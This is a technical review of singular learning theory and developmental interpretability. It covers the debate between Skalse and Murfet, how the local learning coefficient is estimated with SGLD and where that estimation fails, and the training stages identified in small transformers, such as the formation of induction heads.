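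Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies weights that have already reached zero loss and keep moving because of random noise. For example, the function w₁²w₂⁴ has zero loss on both axes, but the LLC is 1/2 at points along the w₂-axis and 1/4 along the w₁-axis. If the weights are on the w₂-axis, noise keeps moving them slightly off it, and the slope that pushes them back also pushes them towards the origin, where the axes cross. The average pull towards the origin has strength 2/|w₂|, so it grows without limit as the weights approach. After reaching the origin, they continue along the w₁-axis, where the LLC is lower, and never return to the w₂-axis.

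Larsson extends this to general losses and finds a candidate process that drifts through regions of lower and lower LLC. This suggests how noisy training could favor degenerate solutions without Bayesian inference. The paper does not prove that the noisy process converges to the candidate. It also assumes noise of equal strength in every direction and a very smooth (real-analytic) loss, which excludes some common networks. Its results concern the limit of a small learning rate on a fixed dataset, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the limit of a growing number of samples. Larsson leaves the connection between these two limits open.

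### Skalse's criticism and the replies

The best-known criticism of the theory is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse argues that gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian sampling in practice that the difference is unimportant. He objects instead that the theory does not explain generalisation, the fact that neural networks usually do well on new data even though they could fit their training data in many ways that would fail.

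Advocates had suggested that the posterior favours degenerate parameter settings, that these settings correspond to simple functions, and that simple functions generalise. Skalse denies that degenerate settings must correspond to simple functions. He describes a 15-parameter model that learns degree-four polynomials, built so that a complicated polynomial has a lower LLC than a simple one that fits the same data. Such a learner would be biased towards complexity. A learner's bias depends on its prior and on how its parameters map to functions, and in Skalse's view the theory abstracts away from both.

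He also objects to the theory on two grounds. First, its main results hold as the number of samples goes to infinity, where classical statistics already explains why learners generalise. Second, the claim that the most singular points dominate the posterior depends on the loss being analytic. The loss is not analytic in networks with ReLU units, a common component whose output has a sharp corner at zero. This second objection is weaker for attention-only transformers, which contain no ReLU units.

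Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who worked on both the toy model and the transformer study, replied in the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He was not sure that the polynomial example worked as given, but agreed that one could build a model with the property Skalse wanted. In his view, the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a particular model, and it need not match a general idea of what makes a function simple.

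Murfet then separated two puzzles. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thought the theory came close to solving. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. He wrote that the theory had not solved this puzzle but had reduced it to the question of why the networks' learning coefficients are low. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet also accepted that some introductory posts had led readers to expect too much.

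In a reply, *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré pointed to a gap between what people want from the theory and what it currently covers, and thought that Skalse's preferred approach could count as part of the theory. Another commenter in the thread disagreed with Skalse about gradient descent, arguing that its difference from sampling matters much more than many people realise. As evidence, they cited small networks trained on modular arithmetic, which sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution exists.

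Murfet, a proponent of the theory, and Skalse, a critic, both expected it to be more useful for sudden changes in training than for generalisation. Murfet said sudden changes were where he saw its value, and Skalse wrote that his own approach would have trouble with them. The bump is therefore the sort of case where both thought the theory might succeed.

Skalse's worry about infinite data still applies to it. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* adds that in a network with very many parameters, the approximation could be wrong by a huge factor at any realistic amount of data, and that the guarantee also requires exact singularities. In the toy model, which had only 18 parameters, the prior's constant alone moved the predicted switch by about a third.

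### What the theory predicts for the bump

If training follows the singular learning process, the weights before the bump would be near a region with no induction circuit, a higher loss and a lower LLC. They would then move fairly quickly to a region with the circuit, a lower loss and a higher LLC. The LLC should be level before and after this move, and rise during it. If the circuit forms in two switches, each should lower the loss and raise the LLC, but the second should lower the loss by less per unit of LLC added.

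The formula also gives two predictions that experimenters could test. Anything that makes induction more useful for prediction, such as text with more repetition, widens the loss gap between the regions and should make the switch happen earlier. In the invented example, doubling the gap from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the switch from about 9,100 samples to about 4,200. Raising the LLC of the region with the circuit, without changing the losses, should delay the switch. Both predictions concern interventions, so confirming them would count towards the dependence standard. But many theories would predict that more useful structures form sooner, so only the predicted dependence on the LLC is distinctive.

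The free energy formula takes the loss and the LLC of each region as inputs, which have to be supplied separately, and it doesn't refer to attention heads. Chen and colleagues could calculate these inputs for polygons. The neural network results Murfet listed in his reply to Skalse covered tanh networks, bounds for shallow ReLU networks, and forthcoming work on deep linear networks, but not transformers. Without these inputs, the theory can't predict how many stages a language model will pass through or which structure will form in each. It also doesn't explain why in-context learning settles near 0.4 nats in models of very different sizes, because the formula uses a region's average loss, not the separate losses at early and late positions.

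Falls in the LLC are harder to explain this way. If one region has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than another, the first two terms of the formula favour it at every sample size. Unless the lower-order terms change this, the posterior does not switch between the regions as the sample size grows, so the transition has no Bayesian antecedent. A network that stays in the worse region for a while must do so for some other reason, such as the better region being hard to reach.

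This problem arises for the induction circuit, because the estimated LLC dips slightly in one of the two stages over which the circuit forms. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but they call a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem. The drift that Larsson describes is a possible cause, but it acts on weights that have already minimised the loss, and the loss is still falling during the bump.

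## How the local learning coefficient is estimated

The free energy formula includes an LLC for each region, but nobody knows how to calculate one exactly for a transformer. Researchers estimate it by perturbing a network's weights and measuring how much the loss rises, which is less when the loss landscape around those weights is more degenerate. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced the procedure in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, and Hoogland and colleagues used it to produce the curves on which they base their account of the bump.

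### From a checkpoint to a number

The procedure starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from some point in training, written w*. A sampler then changes the weights many times by

Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ · ∇L(w) + γ · (w* − w)] + noise

Here ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on a fresh batch of text, and the noise is a random number with variance ε, drawn for each weight. The gradient term pushes the weights towards lower loss, while the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint like a spring. This method is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It is used to explore the weights around the checkpoint rather than to improve the model, although its updates look like ordinary training with added noise. If it works, the weights visit each setting with a frequency proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w) − γ‖w − w*‖²/2), which is a Bayesian posterior confined to the neighbourhood of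 w*.

The estimate compares the loss during this walk with the loss at the start:

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at the checkpoint)

The factor nβ comes from the volume law, if we ignore the term that pulls the sampler back toward the trained weights. If the volume of weights with excess loss below x grows as x^λ, and the sampler visits weights with excess loss x in proportion to e^(−nβx), the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives λ. For the loss w², the average excess is 1/(2nβ), so the result is 1/2, the correct LLC for one quadratic weight.

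Suppose that a checkpoint has a loss of 4.0 nats and that the average loss along the walk is 8.6. With nβ = 21.7, the estimate is 21.7 × 4.6, or about 100. Published values for the two-layer language model are of this order, which implies that the walk raises the loss a lot. In this example, the typical disturbed model predicts text no better than one that gives equal probability to each of the 5,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which would have a loss of 8.5 nats. The exact LLC describes what happens as the excess loss shrinks to zero, whereas the estimate averages over a neighbourhood that includes some very bad models.

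### The settings

Hoogland and colleagues used these settings for the two-layer model, which has about 3.3 million parameters:

| Setting | Value | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step size, ε | 0.001 | The walk does not settle in time | The loss blows up |
| Localization strength, γ | 100 | The walk escapes to lower loss | The spring hides the shape of the loss |
| Inverse temperature times dataset size, nβ | 21.7 | Only coarse structure registers | The sampler needs tiny steps and long walks |
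| Steps per chain | 200 | The estimate is too low | Wasted computing time |
| Number of chains | 20 | The average is noisy | Wasted computing time |

Each estimate uses 20 chains, which are independent walks from the checkpoint. At 200 steps per chain, one estimate takes 4,000 gradient steps, compared with 50,000 to train the model. Estimates for all the checkpoints took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU.

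When a weight has no effect on the loss, ε and γ alone determine how far and how fast it moves. At each step, the spring removes a fraction εγ/2 of its displacement from its starting value, which is 5% at these settings, and the noise adds a random change of about 0.03. The weight's typical distance from its starting value levels off at about 0.1 after roughly 20 steps. Two hundred steps are therefore enough for such a weight, but may not be enough for every combination of weights.

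The inverse temperature β sets the weight of the loss relative to the noise. In Watanabe's theory the best value is 1/log n, which gives nβ ≈ 72,000 for a dataset of a million texts. Hoogland and colleagues found that values based on a large n force the step size down until the gradient overwhelms the noise, so they replaced n with the batch size of 100, which gives nβ = 100/log 100 ≈ 21.7. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, defend such changes on the grounds that Watanabe's theorem still holds if β is a constant multiple of 1/log n. But using the batch size keeps nβ at 21.7 however large the dataset is, so β shrinks like 1/n, faster than the theorem allows. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that these estimates approach the true LLC as the dataset grows.

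The low nβ also gives the spring more influence. For a loss of a·w², the exact LLC is 1/2 whatever the value of a. With the spring included, the estimator gives

½ × 1 / (1 + γ/(2nβa))

At the settings for the language model, this is 0.45 when a = 23, 0.25 when a = 2.3 and 0.05 when a = 0.23. Unlike the exact LLC, the estimate therefore partly measures curvature, and it would fall if the basin around the weights merely became wider during the bump. Lau and colleagues note that their estimates for this model are a small fraction of its parameter count. Real degeneracy and the spring could each account for some of that gap.

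### Failure modes and tuning

The most obvious failure is divergence, in which too large a step size makes each step overshoot, and the loss climbs until the estimate is enormous or the computer returns an error value. Non-convergence is easier to miss. The loss is still rising slowly when the chain ends, so the average is too low. Lau and colleagues warn that even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. They recommend discarding the early part of each chain and averaging only the losses after the curve has flattened.

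The estimate can also be negative, although a true LLC is always positive. This happens when a chain moves to a region with lower loss than the checkpoint. A stronger spring, smaller steps or a shorter chain can prevent this, but each also limits how much of the neighbourhood the chain covers.

To choose settings, Hoogland and colleagues ran a grid of values for step size, γ and β, and plotted the running estimate against the number of steps for each combination. They looked for settings where the estimate levelled off before the chain ended. Among these, they recommend the smallest γ that prevents escapes and the largest β the sampler can handle, up to 1/log n. They tuned on late checkpoints and then tried the same settings on some earlier ones, because settings that work well at the end of training can diverge near the beginning.

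Lau and colleagues also check for numerical errors using the acceptance probability from a related sampler, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). This is the probability of accepting each step, and it drops when the step size causes large numerical errors. They use it only as a diagnostic and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95.

Researchers can use these checks to detect a sampler that has broken down or has not finished, but to tell whether a stable estimate is correct, they need networks whose LLC they already know.

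### Tests against known values

Mathematicians have worked out the exact LLCs for deep linear networks. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between, so they compute the same functions as a single matrix. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, which makes the loss landscape highly degenerate.

Lau and colleagues generated hundreds of these networks, with up to 100 million parameters, and found that their estimates closely followed the theoretical values. They had to tune the step size separately for each range of network sizes. They ran chains of 10,000 to 50,000 steps and used the last tenth of each.

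This is encouraging for the method, but it is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate for language models. The deep linear tests used a spring of γ = 1 and, for the larger networks, an nβ of about 72,000. The ratio of γ to nβ, which determines how much the spring distorts the result, is more than 300,000 times as high at the language model's settings.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) acknowledges that using small batches instead of the full dataset gives up the theoretical guarantee that the estimates are unbiased. But in a small network with two hidden layers, estimates from SGLD agreed with those from MALA, which uses the full dataset at each step, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples.

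Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a more demanding benchmark. Lau and colleagues had compared their estimates with the lowest LLC among a network's best parameter settings, which is only a lower bound on the LLC of any particular one. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated settings of varying degeneracy whose own LLCs they could calculate, and tested five samplers on them. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages.

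The best results came from two variants that adjust the step size separately for each weight, based on its recent gradients. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD, one of the two, because its failures are obvious when the step size is too large. The variants also ranked pairs of networks by LLC more accurately, which matters most when tracking the LLC over training.

Plain SGLD estimated the LLC accurately at the less degenerate settings but consistently underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. If the same is true for transformers, SGLD would correctly show a fall in the LLC but exaggerate its size, because it would underestimate the lower value by more.

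Hitchcock and Hoogland then estimated LLCs for individual attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. No exact values exist for this model, so they could only compare how consistent the estimates were. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training, but plain SGLD did not. They also found that plain SGLD can return plausible but inaccurate values with no obvious warning sign. The published curves for the two-layer model come from plain SGLD, so an obvious check would be to repeat them with RMSProp-SGLD.

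No theory explains why any of these samplers work on such networks. The standard convergence proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from some point. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly when there are two or more layers. Earlier mathematical results show that the simplest version of the sampler eventually diverges under such conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland suggest that the chains succeed because they stay in a limited region, but what determines that region is an open problem.

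### Which features survive a change of settings

Hoogland and colleagues ran most of their robustness tests on a second model, a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. They varied the dataset from 1,024 to 524,288 examples and found that, above a certain size, it made little difference. Batch size also made little difference within the range they tried. When they changed the exact form of the loss to match the theory more closely, the ranking of checkpoints by estimated LLC stayed the same, and the estimates hardly changed except at the last checkpoint.

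The random noise affects the estimates somewhat more. Hoogland and colleagues reuse the same sequence of noise and batches at every checkpoint, so that differences between checkpoints don't come from different random draws. With new noise at each checkpoint, the regression model's curve was rougher but had the same overall shape. Estimates made with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. That is small compared with this curve's main rise of about 170, but a change of only a few units could easily be noise.

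For the language model, most of the evidence concerns whether the results repeat across training runs. Lau and colleagues trained it ten times and got very similar estimates at the end of each run. Hoogland and colleagues compared five runs and found the same first four stages in each, including the two in which the induction circuit forms. Late in training, the curves differed more, and the estimates were too noisy to interpret. The repeated runs make it unlikely that the early turns in the curves are due to one random initialization. But a distortion caused by the sampler's settings would recur in every run that used similar settings.

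The absolute values of LLC estimates are their least reliable feature because they depend on γ and nβ. So for networks whose true LLC is unknown, Lau and colleagues use only relative values, and they keep the sampler's settings fixed when comparing them. Less is known about whether a different β would move the turning points of an LLC curve. According to Chen and Murfet, research on transformers had hardly examined the effect of β except to choose a workable value.

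### Estimation away from a minimum

This method assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum, which it usually isn't during training. The sampler should therefore drift towards lower loss and return an estimate that is too low. Hoogland and colleagues still obtained stable estimates once the term pulling the sampler back towards the checkpoint was strong enough, which is puzzling.

A simple case shows how large the error could be. If the loss around the checkpoint is a plain slope with a gradient of length g, the chain settles slightly downhill, where the spring balances the slope. This changes the estimate by −(nβ)²g²/γ, or −4.7g² at the language model's settings. A gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the whole dip of 1.57 that occurs while the previous-token heads form. Upward curvature would reduce the effect, and a slope that stayed the same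 from one checkpoint to the next would lower both estimates equally. A stable estimate can still contain this error, because a strong spring would keep the chain steady even on a slope.

Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the procedure measures the LLC of some other loss function, one for which the current weights are at a critical point. Chen and Murfet propose a candidate, the loss on a simplified "effective" distribution of text. They break the statistics of text into patterns, which they call modes, rank them by strength, and remove the weak ones. For example, a frequent pair of adjacent tokens can be a stronger mode than a rare pair. A half-trained model may have learned everything it currently can about the strong modes but very little about the weak ones. Its weights could then be near a minimum of the loss on the effective distribution, though not of the loss on real text.

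Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimator gives nearly the same result for both distributions. The main assumption is that removing the weak modes hardly changes the model's loss or its gradient. They write that the argument makes the minimum more plausible but does not completely resolve the puzzle.

Their proof also assumes that the curvature of the loss is less than γ/(nβ) in every direction, which is harder to accept. This limit is 30 at the settings they used for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and it would be only 4.6 for the two-layer language model. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but a small image network had a maximum curvature of about 150. When the condition holds, the spring is stiffer than the loss in every direction, so the estimator counts each quadratic direction at less than half its true value. The theorem's protection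 against weak modes therefore applies only where the spring already distorts the estimate.

On their account, a higher β should make the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns, while a lower β should leave it sensitive only to coarse ones. If so, a single curve shows the model's development at one level of detail, and curves at several values of β might reveal different stage boundaries.

### How to read a rise or a dip

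The estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from the average loss along the chains, so it rises whenever training lowers the checkpoint's loss and the average stays the same. Between steps 8,500 and 17,000 of the main run, when the induction heads form, the test loss fell by 0.40 nats and the LLC estimate rose by 8.62. If the average along the chains had not changed, a fall of 0.40 would have raised the estimate by 21.7 × 0.40, or about 8.7. The drop in the loss therefore accounts for almost the entire rise.

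During the dip just before it, between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the loss fell by 0.18 nats. That alone would have raised the estimate by 3.9, but the estimate fell by 1.57. The average loss along the chains must therefore have fallen by about 0.25 nats, which means the disturbed models improved more than the undisturbed one. This comparison is approximate because the test loss and the sampler's losses come from different samples of the same text collection. The dip is much smaller than the other change, but it is more informative because a loss curve could not have shown this difference in improvement.

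An estimated curve is good evidence of when the network's response to disturbance changes, as long as the settings stay fixed and the change recurs across training runs. It is much weaker evidence that the exact LLC has changed, because curvature, slope and the checkpoint's loss can all affect the estimate. Measuring the gradient at the checkpoints on either side of the dip would show whether slope alone could have produced it.

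## The stages found in small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of a small language model into five stages at the points where its LLC curve went flat, then looked for changes in the network that matched those stages. The two parts of the induction circuit started forming in different stages, the previous-token heads in the third and the induction heads in the fourth. The work first appeared as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). A revision was retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and the 2025 journal version replaced "Drives" with "and". The stage boundaries stayed the same across versions, but the claims about them became more modest.

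### The training run

The language model has two layers, each with eight attention heads, and no MLP layers. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because Olsson and colleagues had already studied it. About three quarters of the model's 3.4 million parameters convert tokens into vectors or vectors into predictions. Training ran for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 texts, each 1,024 tokens long, for a total of about 5 billion tokens.

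This run is easier to interpret than the ones from 2022. In the small 2022 models, the learning rate was still rising around the time the window opened. In this run it was constant, so a learning rate schedule cannot have produced the stages. Most of the new analysis also used a checkpoint every 10 million tokens, whereas Olsson and colleagues saved one about every 50 million. The third stage lasts about 200 million tokens, so the older spacing would have provided only about four checkpoints within it.

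### How the rule cuts the curve

The rule first fits a smooth curve to the LLC estimates with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical method. It then calculates the slope of that curve against the logarithm of the training step. It marks a boundary wherever the slope is zero, or wherever it comes closest to zero and is below a small tolerance.

Some boundaries are therefore turning points, where the curve switches between rising and falling. Others are slowdowns, where a rise slows before continuing. In the language model, the third stage begins and ends at turning points. The boundaries at the end of the first and fourth stages are slowdowns, and a stricter tolerance could remove them.

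The logarithm matters only for the slowdowns, because the slope against log time is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so both are zero at the same points. Late in training, the multiplication makes a big difference. The LLC estimate rises about 19 times as fast in the fourth stage as in the fifth in ordinary time, but less than 8 times as fast in log time. With a fixed tolerance on the slope in ordinary time, much of the late training could count as one long plateau.

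Hoogland and colleagues list four choices that affect the result: the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance. Once someone has fixed these, the rule needs no further judgement, but the number of stages may still reflect these choices and not just the network. When they relaxed the tolerance for their linear regression model, several more candidate boundaries appeared.

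The stage boundaries are more robust for the induction circuit. Neither boundary of the third stage depends on the tolerance, but both depend on the smoothing, because heavy smoothing would erase a dip of only 1.57 units.

### Five stages in the language model

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
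| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams, use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

In LM1, the model learns bigrams, or which token tends to follow which. Its predictions typically improve on the second halves of split words, such as "ab/out" and "strugg/le". Hoogland and colleagues counted the token pairs in the training data and measured the mismatch between those frequencies and the model's predictions. The mismatch was smallest at step 900, when it was within 0.3 nats of the lowest possible value. The predictions then moved away from the bigram frequencies because the model had begun to use more than the current token.

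Two other measurements change at the same step. Until step 900, setting the positional embedding (the learned vectors that encode each token's position in the text) to zero makes no noticeable difference to the loss, but from then on it makes the loss worse. The score for common n-grams, which are sequences of several tokens, also starts to climb. Because three measurements agree, this is the best supported boundary in the run, even though it is only a slowdown in the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that their small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens made the plateau more prominent, since each bigram is rarer in a larger vocabulary.

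During LM2, the model learns to complete common sequences of three and four tokens, such as "L/in/ux". The n-gram score is the model's average loss at a given position in ordinary text divided by its loss on the last token of such a sequence. It starts near 1 and rises to several times that. The positional vectors also come to lie almost along a line. By step 6,400, a single direction accounts for 94% of the variation among them, compared with about 61% if they had drifted at random. This makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

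LM3 is the short stage in which the previous-token heads begin to form. Two first-layer heads start attending more to the preceding token, and continue to do so through LM4. The test measures this attention on random tokens, so the heads cannot be responding to familiar phrases.

In LM4, two second-layer heads develop high prefix-matching scores and the ICL score drops, which means in-context learning improves. As in the 2022 models, predictions for the later letters of "Dursley" improve once the name has appeared. Hoogland and colleagues first describe the prefix-matching score as attention to the token *after* the earlier occurrence of the current token, which is where an induction head should look. In the appendix of the later version, however, they describe it as attention to the earlier occurrence itself, which would pick out a different kind of head. The simultaneous improvement in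 in-context learning suggests that the first description is right.

Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LM5, although the loss falls almost as much as it does in LM4. None of their measurements captured what the model learns over those 33,000 steps. They say their list of developments is not exhaustive.

Earlier work found that a model with no attention layers learns bigrams, a one-layer model learns skip-trigrams (patterns in which one earlier token, not necessarily adjacent, helps to predict the next), and a two-layer model learns induction. A single two-layer model appears to go through a similar progression during training.

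### The circuit begins before LM3

The parts of the circuit start to connect well before they do anything measurable. Hoogland and colleagues measured how far an induction head's keys read from the directions in which an earlier head writes, using a K-composition score:

K-composition = ‖M·N‖ / (‖M‖ · ‖N‖)

N is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, M is the matrix that the later head uses to match queries with keys, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If nothing the earlier head writes affects this matching, the score is zero. The score is computed from the weights alone, without any text.

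The two future induction heads begin to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, soon after step 900. Neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs show any sign of induction then. In later stages they continue to compose with the two previous-token heads, while their composition scores with other first-layer heads drop. So the induction heads seem to start with broad connections to the first layer and then keep the useful ones.

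This is some of the most interesting evidence in the study, but Hoogland and colleagues used the composition scores to decide which first-layer heads belong to the circuit. Selection therefore partly explains the high final scores, though not the early start. A high score also shows only that one head could read what another writes, and nobody removed these early connections to see whether the induction heads would still form.

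The phase change reported in 2022 can now be divided into a sequence of changes. Connections between the heads start to form after about 900 training steps, previous-token attention in the circuit's heads rises from about step 6,500, and induction follows from about step 8,500. The improvement in in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues used to mark the start and end of the phase change, happens mainly in LM4. The phase change spans LM3 and LM4 when measured by the heads' behavior, but it starts earlier when measured by the weights.

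The new division also makes the event look less sudden. LM4 takes 8,500 steps, as many as all the earlier training. Hoogland and colleagues chose the word "stage" partly for this reason. In mathematics, a phase transition is a move from one critical point to another as some control variable changes, and the move can be slow in ordinary time. They cite transitions that take days in developing cells. This use of the term is reasonable, but it means the account no longer explains why the change is fast, which was part of its purpose.

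The start of LM3 is the boundary that adds the most new content. The language model's boundaries are harder to see in the loss curve than the early ones in the regression model, and this one marks the start of a specific change in two heads. However, Hoogland and colleagues already knew from earlier work that previous-token heads and induction heads would form, and they chose their measurements accordingly, so this was not a blind prediction. They describe the match between stages and changes as rough. A stricter test would be to fix the boundaries first, then calculate how often equally spaced or randomly placed boundaries would match the head scores just as well.

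### Five runs and a second probe

All five training runs went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them the rule divided LM5 further. Hoogland and colleagues saw signs of this division in the main run too, but drew no conclusion from them. The first four stages are therefore repeatable for this model, but the total number of stages varies between runs.

The first version of the study used a second probe, called essential dynamics. It records the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs at each checkpoint and keeps only the three directions in which those outputs vary most. Training then traces a curve through three-dimensional space. At most points the way the curve bends is changing, but sometimes it turns sharply or behaves for a while as if circling a fixed point. When this happens at the same time from every angle, the paper calls it a "form".

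The language model has two forms, at about 7,000 and 17,700 steps. These are close to the start of LM3 and the end of LM4, so the second probe supports the outer boundaries of the period in which the circuit develops. No form appears near step 8,500, the boundary between LM3 and LM4. By this method alone, the circuit's development would look like one event, much as it did in 2022. Olsson and colleagues had seen the first of these forms, which looked like a sharp corner because they had few checkpoints.

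The division into LM3 and LM4 could still be right, because essential dynamics uses only the model's outputs, and the heads could change in two steps while the outputs changed in one. But this result does mean that the boundary between them depends on the dip in the LLC and on the head scores. The journal version leaves essential dynamics out.

### A one-layer model with a similar dip

If the dip in LM3 came from the first half of the induction circuit, it should not appear in a model that cannot build the circuit. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model on the same task. Its early development closely matched that of the two-layer model. At step 900, the same checkpoint as in the two-layer model, the one-layer model's predictions came closest to the bigram frequencies, its positional embedding became useful and its n-gram scores began to improve.

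The LLC curve differed in that the estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 was the second boundary instead of the first. After this fall, the loss curve had a noticeable bump. Hoogland and colleagues noted the similarity to LM3, where a fall in the estimate also comes before a bump in the loss, but did not investigate it closely.

This comparison weakens the link between the dip and the induction circuit. A one-layer model has no later layer to use a previous-token head's output, yet it shows the same fall followed by a bump. Both falls may reflect a more general change that often comes before fast learning, such as heads taking on distinct roles. Alternatively, a steeper slope could have lowered both estimates, since the slope may steepen as a model nears a period of faster improvement.

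### Why the fall is hard to explain

LM1, LM2, LM4 and LM5 combine a falling loss with a rising LLC, as in the standard singular learning process. LM3 does not.

To include LM3, the first version of the study described two types of transition. In type A the loss falls and the LLC rises, while in type B the loss stays about the same and the LLC falls. According to that version, a Bayesian posterior should make both types of transition as the sample size grows. The journal version acknowledges that an ideal posterior would not start in the more complex of two regions with equal loss, and suggests that type B transitions may come from differences between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. LM3 also fits type B poorly, since its loss falls by 0.18 nats, nearly half as much as in LM4.

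The language model's LLC estimate may fall because of weight decay, which is unrelated to the theory. Weight decay constantly shrinks weights that do not help reduce the loss, and this could simplify the network. But the regression model is trained without weight decay, and its LLC estimate falls by much more.

Specialisation among the heads is another candidate. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer attention-only models to sort lists of numbers. The heads divided the range of numbers between them, which is simpler than having several heads handle overlapping ranges, and the LLC fell as they specialised. The heads specialised with or without weight decay.

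Something similar may happen in LM3. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall is related to interaction between heads, and the future induction heads do lose some of their connections to other first-layer heads. But the sorting model has only one layer, so its heads divide a task without forming a chain in which one depends on another. The parallel makes specialisation a plausible cause of the fall in LM3 but doesn't show that it is the cause.

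### A timing calculation and why it fails

The free energy formula gives the sample size at which a Bayesian learner should switch between two regions, so it is tempting to try it on LM4. The LLC estimate rises by 8.62 and the loss falls by 0.40. The switch should therefore occur when

n / log n = 8.62 / 0.40 ≈ 21.6

which gives n ≈ 99. In reality, LM4 begins after 8,500 steps of 100 texts each, or about 850,000 texts. For the formula to put the switch there, the LLC would have to rise by about 25,000.

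Hoogland and colleagues make no such prediction. These inputs are not strictly valid, because the weights at the boundaries are not at local minima, the estimates are meaningful only relative to each other, and no theorem equates the number of texts seen in training with the sample size in the formula.

The answer of 99 also has a simpler source in the batch size, which the researchers used to set nβ to 100 / log 100. During LM4 the estimate rose by almost exactly nβ times the fall in loss, so dividing the rise by the fall gives back nβ, and solving for n gives back a batch size of about 100. Because the calculation only recovers this input, it is not evidence about when the circuit should form, and its failure doesn't count against the theory.

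The same problem affects another check. In the singular learning process, each switch should lower the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. The figures for LM1, LM2 and LM4 fall in that order, at 0.088, 0.054 and 0.046 nats per unit. But LM5 gives 0.19, by far the highest. If LM3 and LM4 are counted as a single switch, they give 0.082, which is higher than LM2. The theory's ordering therefore holds only for some ways of grouping the stages, and the estimates depend too much on the sampler for either result to be strong evidence.

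The purely empirical formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted is also inaccurate here. For this batch size and text length, it predicts that induction heads emerge after about 1,400 steps, roughly a sixth of the actual number. This is not a fair test, because the smallest models in their comparison were about 15 times larger, but it suggests that neither approach can yet predict the onset in a model this small.

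### A second case: learning linear regression

The second model learns to find a linear rule from examples in its input. Each text contains up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus some noise. The weights are the same throughout a text but differ between texts, so the model can predict y well only by working out the weights from earlier pairs. The network has about 52,000 parameters and two layers, each with four attention heads and an MLP. It trained for 500,000 steps.

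The rule again finds five stages. The last column of the table is the fall in loss multiplied by this model's nβ, which was 66.7. This is how much the fall in loss would raise the estimate if the average loss along the chains stayed the same.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | Rise from the loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 21.3 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | 147 |
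| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | 4.7 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | 3.3 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | 1.9 |

In LR1, the model learns to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess given only the average rule. In LR2, it learns to use the examples, which improves its predictions early in a sequence but temporarily worsens them later in the sequence. The language model followed the same broad pattern, learning the best predictions available from the current token before it learned to use its context.

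During LR3 and LR4, the model keeps improving on typical inputs but gets worse on unusually large ones. Many of the weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, shrink to nearly zero. The shrinking starts in the layer just before the output and spreads to earlier layers in LR4. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5.

The table's last column shows that the two large rises in the LLC estimate add little information to the loss curve. In LR1 and LR2, the estimate rises by almost exactly the amount implied by the fall in loss, as it does in LM4. Over those stages, the LLC curve is nearly the loss curve turned upside down and rescaled. Hoogland and colleagues note that the boundaries at the ends of LR1 and LR2 are clearly visible in the loss.

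The falls are more informative. In LR4, the loss improved by only 0.05, but the average loss along the chains must have improved by about 0.7, so the network had become much less sensitive to disturbance while its performance barely changed. A fall of 44 units is also about ten times the spread between repeated estimates.

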